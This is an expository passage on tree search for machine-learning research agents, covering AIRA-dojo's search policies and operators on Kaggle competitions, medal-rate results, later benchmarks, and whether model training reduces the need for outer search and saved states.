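Machine-learning competitions suit tree search because the agent can measure its progress and return to any earlier version. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, 2025) studied tree search using AIRA-dojo, a system for testing agents on past Kaggle competitions. Each node in the tree is a complete program that trains a model and makes predictions. To return to a node, the system only has to load that program and run it in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the computing environment.

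Each program divides the training data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. The average score guides the search, so no language model has to estimate how good the program is.

Toledo and colleagues separate the search policy, which chooses a program to work on, from the operators, which are prompts for changing it. An operator can draft a new program, fix an error, improve a working program, or combine two programs. They compared three policies:

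- Greedy search always improves the program with the best score.
- MCTS chooses the next program with UCT.
- Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs, changes them, and combines some of them.

Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU per task, whichever search policy it used. Most of the tests used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons of outer search policies on such a model.

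MCTS and evolutionary search gained little over greedy search when they used the operators from AIDE, an earlier agent. Toledo and colleagues then wrote better operators. When these draft or improve a program, they show the model what it has already tried from the same starting point, to encourage something different. When they fix an error, they show the model its earlier attempts to fix it, so it doesn't keep making and undoing the same change. The best combination of operators and search policy won a medal in 47.7% of attempts on 22 competitions, compared with 39.6% for the previous best system. More elaborate search helped only once the model made better proposals. Similarly, Tree of Thoughts gained more from a better generator than from a better evaluator.

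An agent that compares many programs by their measured scores may still choose one that did well on the agent's own test data partly by luck. Choosing the final program by its score on the competition's hidden test data would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points, at least as much as the gain from better operators and search.

Later results also leave open how elaborate the search needs to be. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents. One that keeps a change only if it improves the score matched The AI Scientist v2, which uses best-first tree search. Both did much better than the other four.

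Current agents win far more medals than those in the 2025 study. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 57 of the full benchmark's 75 competitions (76.0%), with 48 hours per competition, though this was a single run and used newer models. More time can bring small gains. On 30 competitions, the average percentile rank of *AIRA₂* (2026), the successor to the AIRA agents, rose from 81.5% after 24 hours to 83.1% after 72.

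### Does training make outer search unnecessary?

Better-trained models have improved research agents more than better search rules have. When Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.2, TreeSeeker's scores rose by 23 to 39 points, while replacing Flash-Searcher with TreeSeeker added at most 6 points. They also list published results for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which scored 68%, 55% and 59% on the three benchmarks, well above TreeSeeker. The test conditions differed, but a trained model doesn't need TreeSeeker's rules to do this kind of research well.

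Training can also reduce how often an agent backtracks. On SWE-bench Verified, the untrained TreeFlex model returned to an earlier node in 43.0% of its attempts. After the most successful training run, it did so in 12.2% and solved more tasks. The model may have learned to choose better first steps, so it had fewer mistakes to undo, or to repair mistakes without going back.

Saved states can still help despite these results. After both had been trained, TreeFlex beat repeated ReAct attempts on BrowseComp-Plus with a similar number of searches and page reads. Longer reasoning can't replace documents the agent hasn't opened or remove a bad edit from a folder of code. An outer program can restore saved states even if a trained model makes all the decisions, so training and saved states can be used together. Training seems most likely to replace the fixed rule for choosing a branch.

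The case for outer search is strongest in programming and machine learning, where tests can measure progress and the agent can restore earlier versions from saved copies. Even there, search has to beat simpler uses of the same computation, as the retry baselines on HumanEval showed. The case is much weaker for an agent that books travel on a live website. The agent can compare flights in several branches, because viewing them doesn't change anything, but it should stop branching before it pays.
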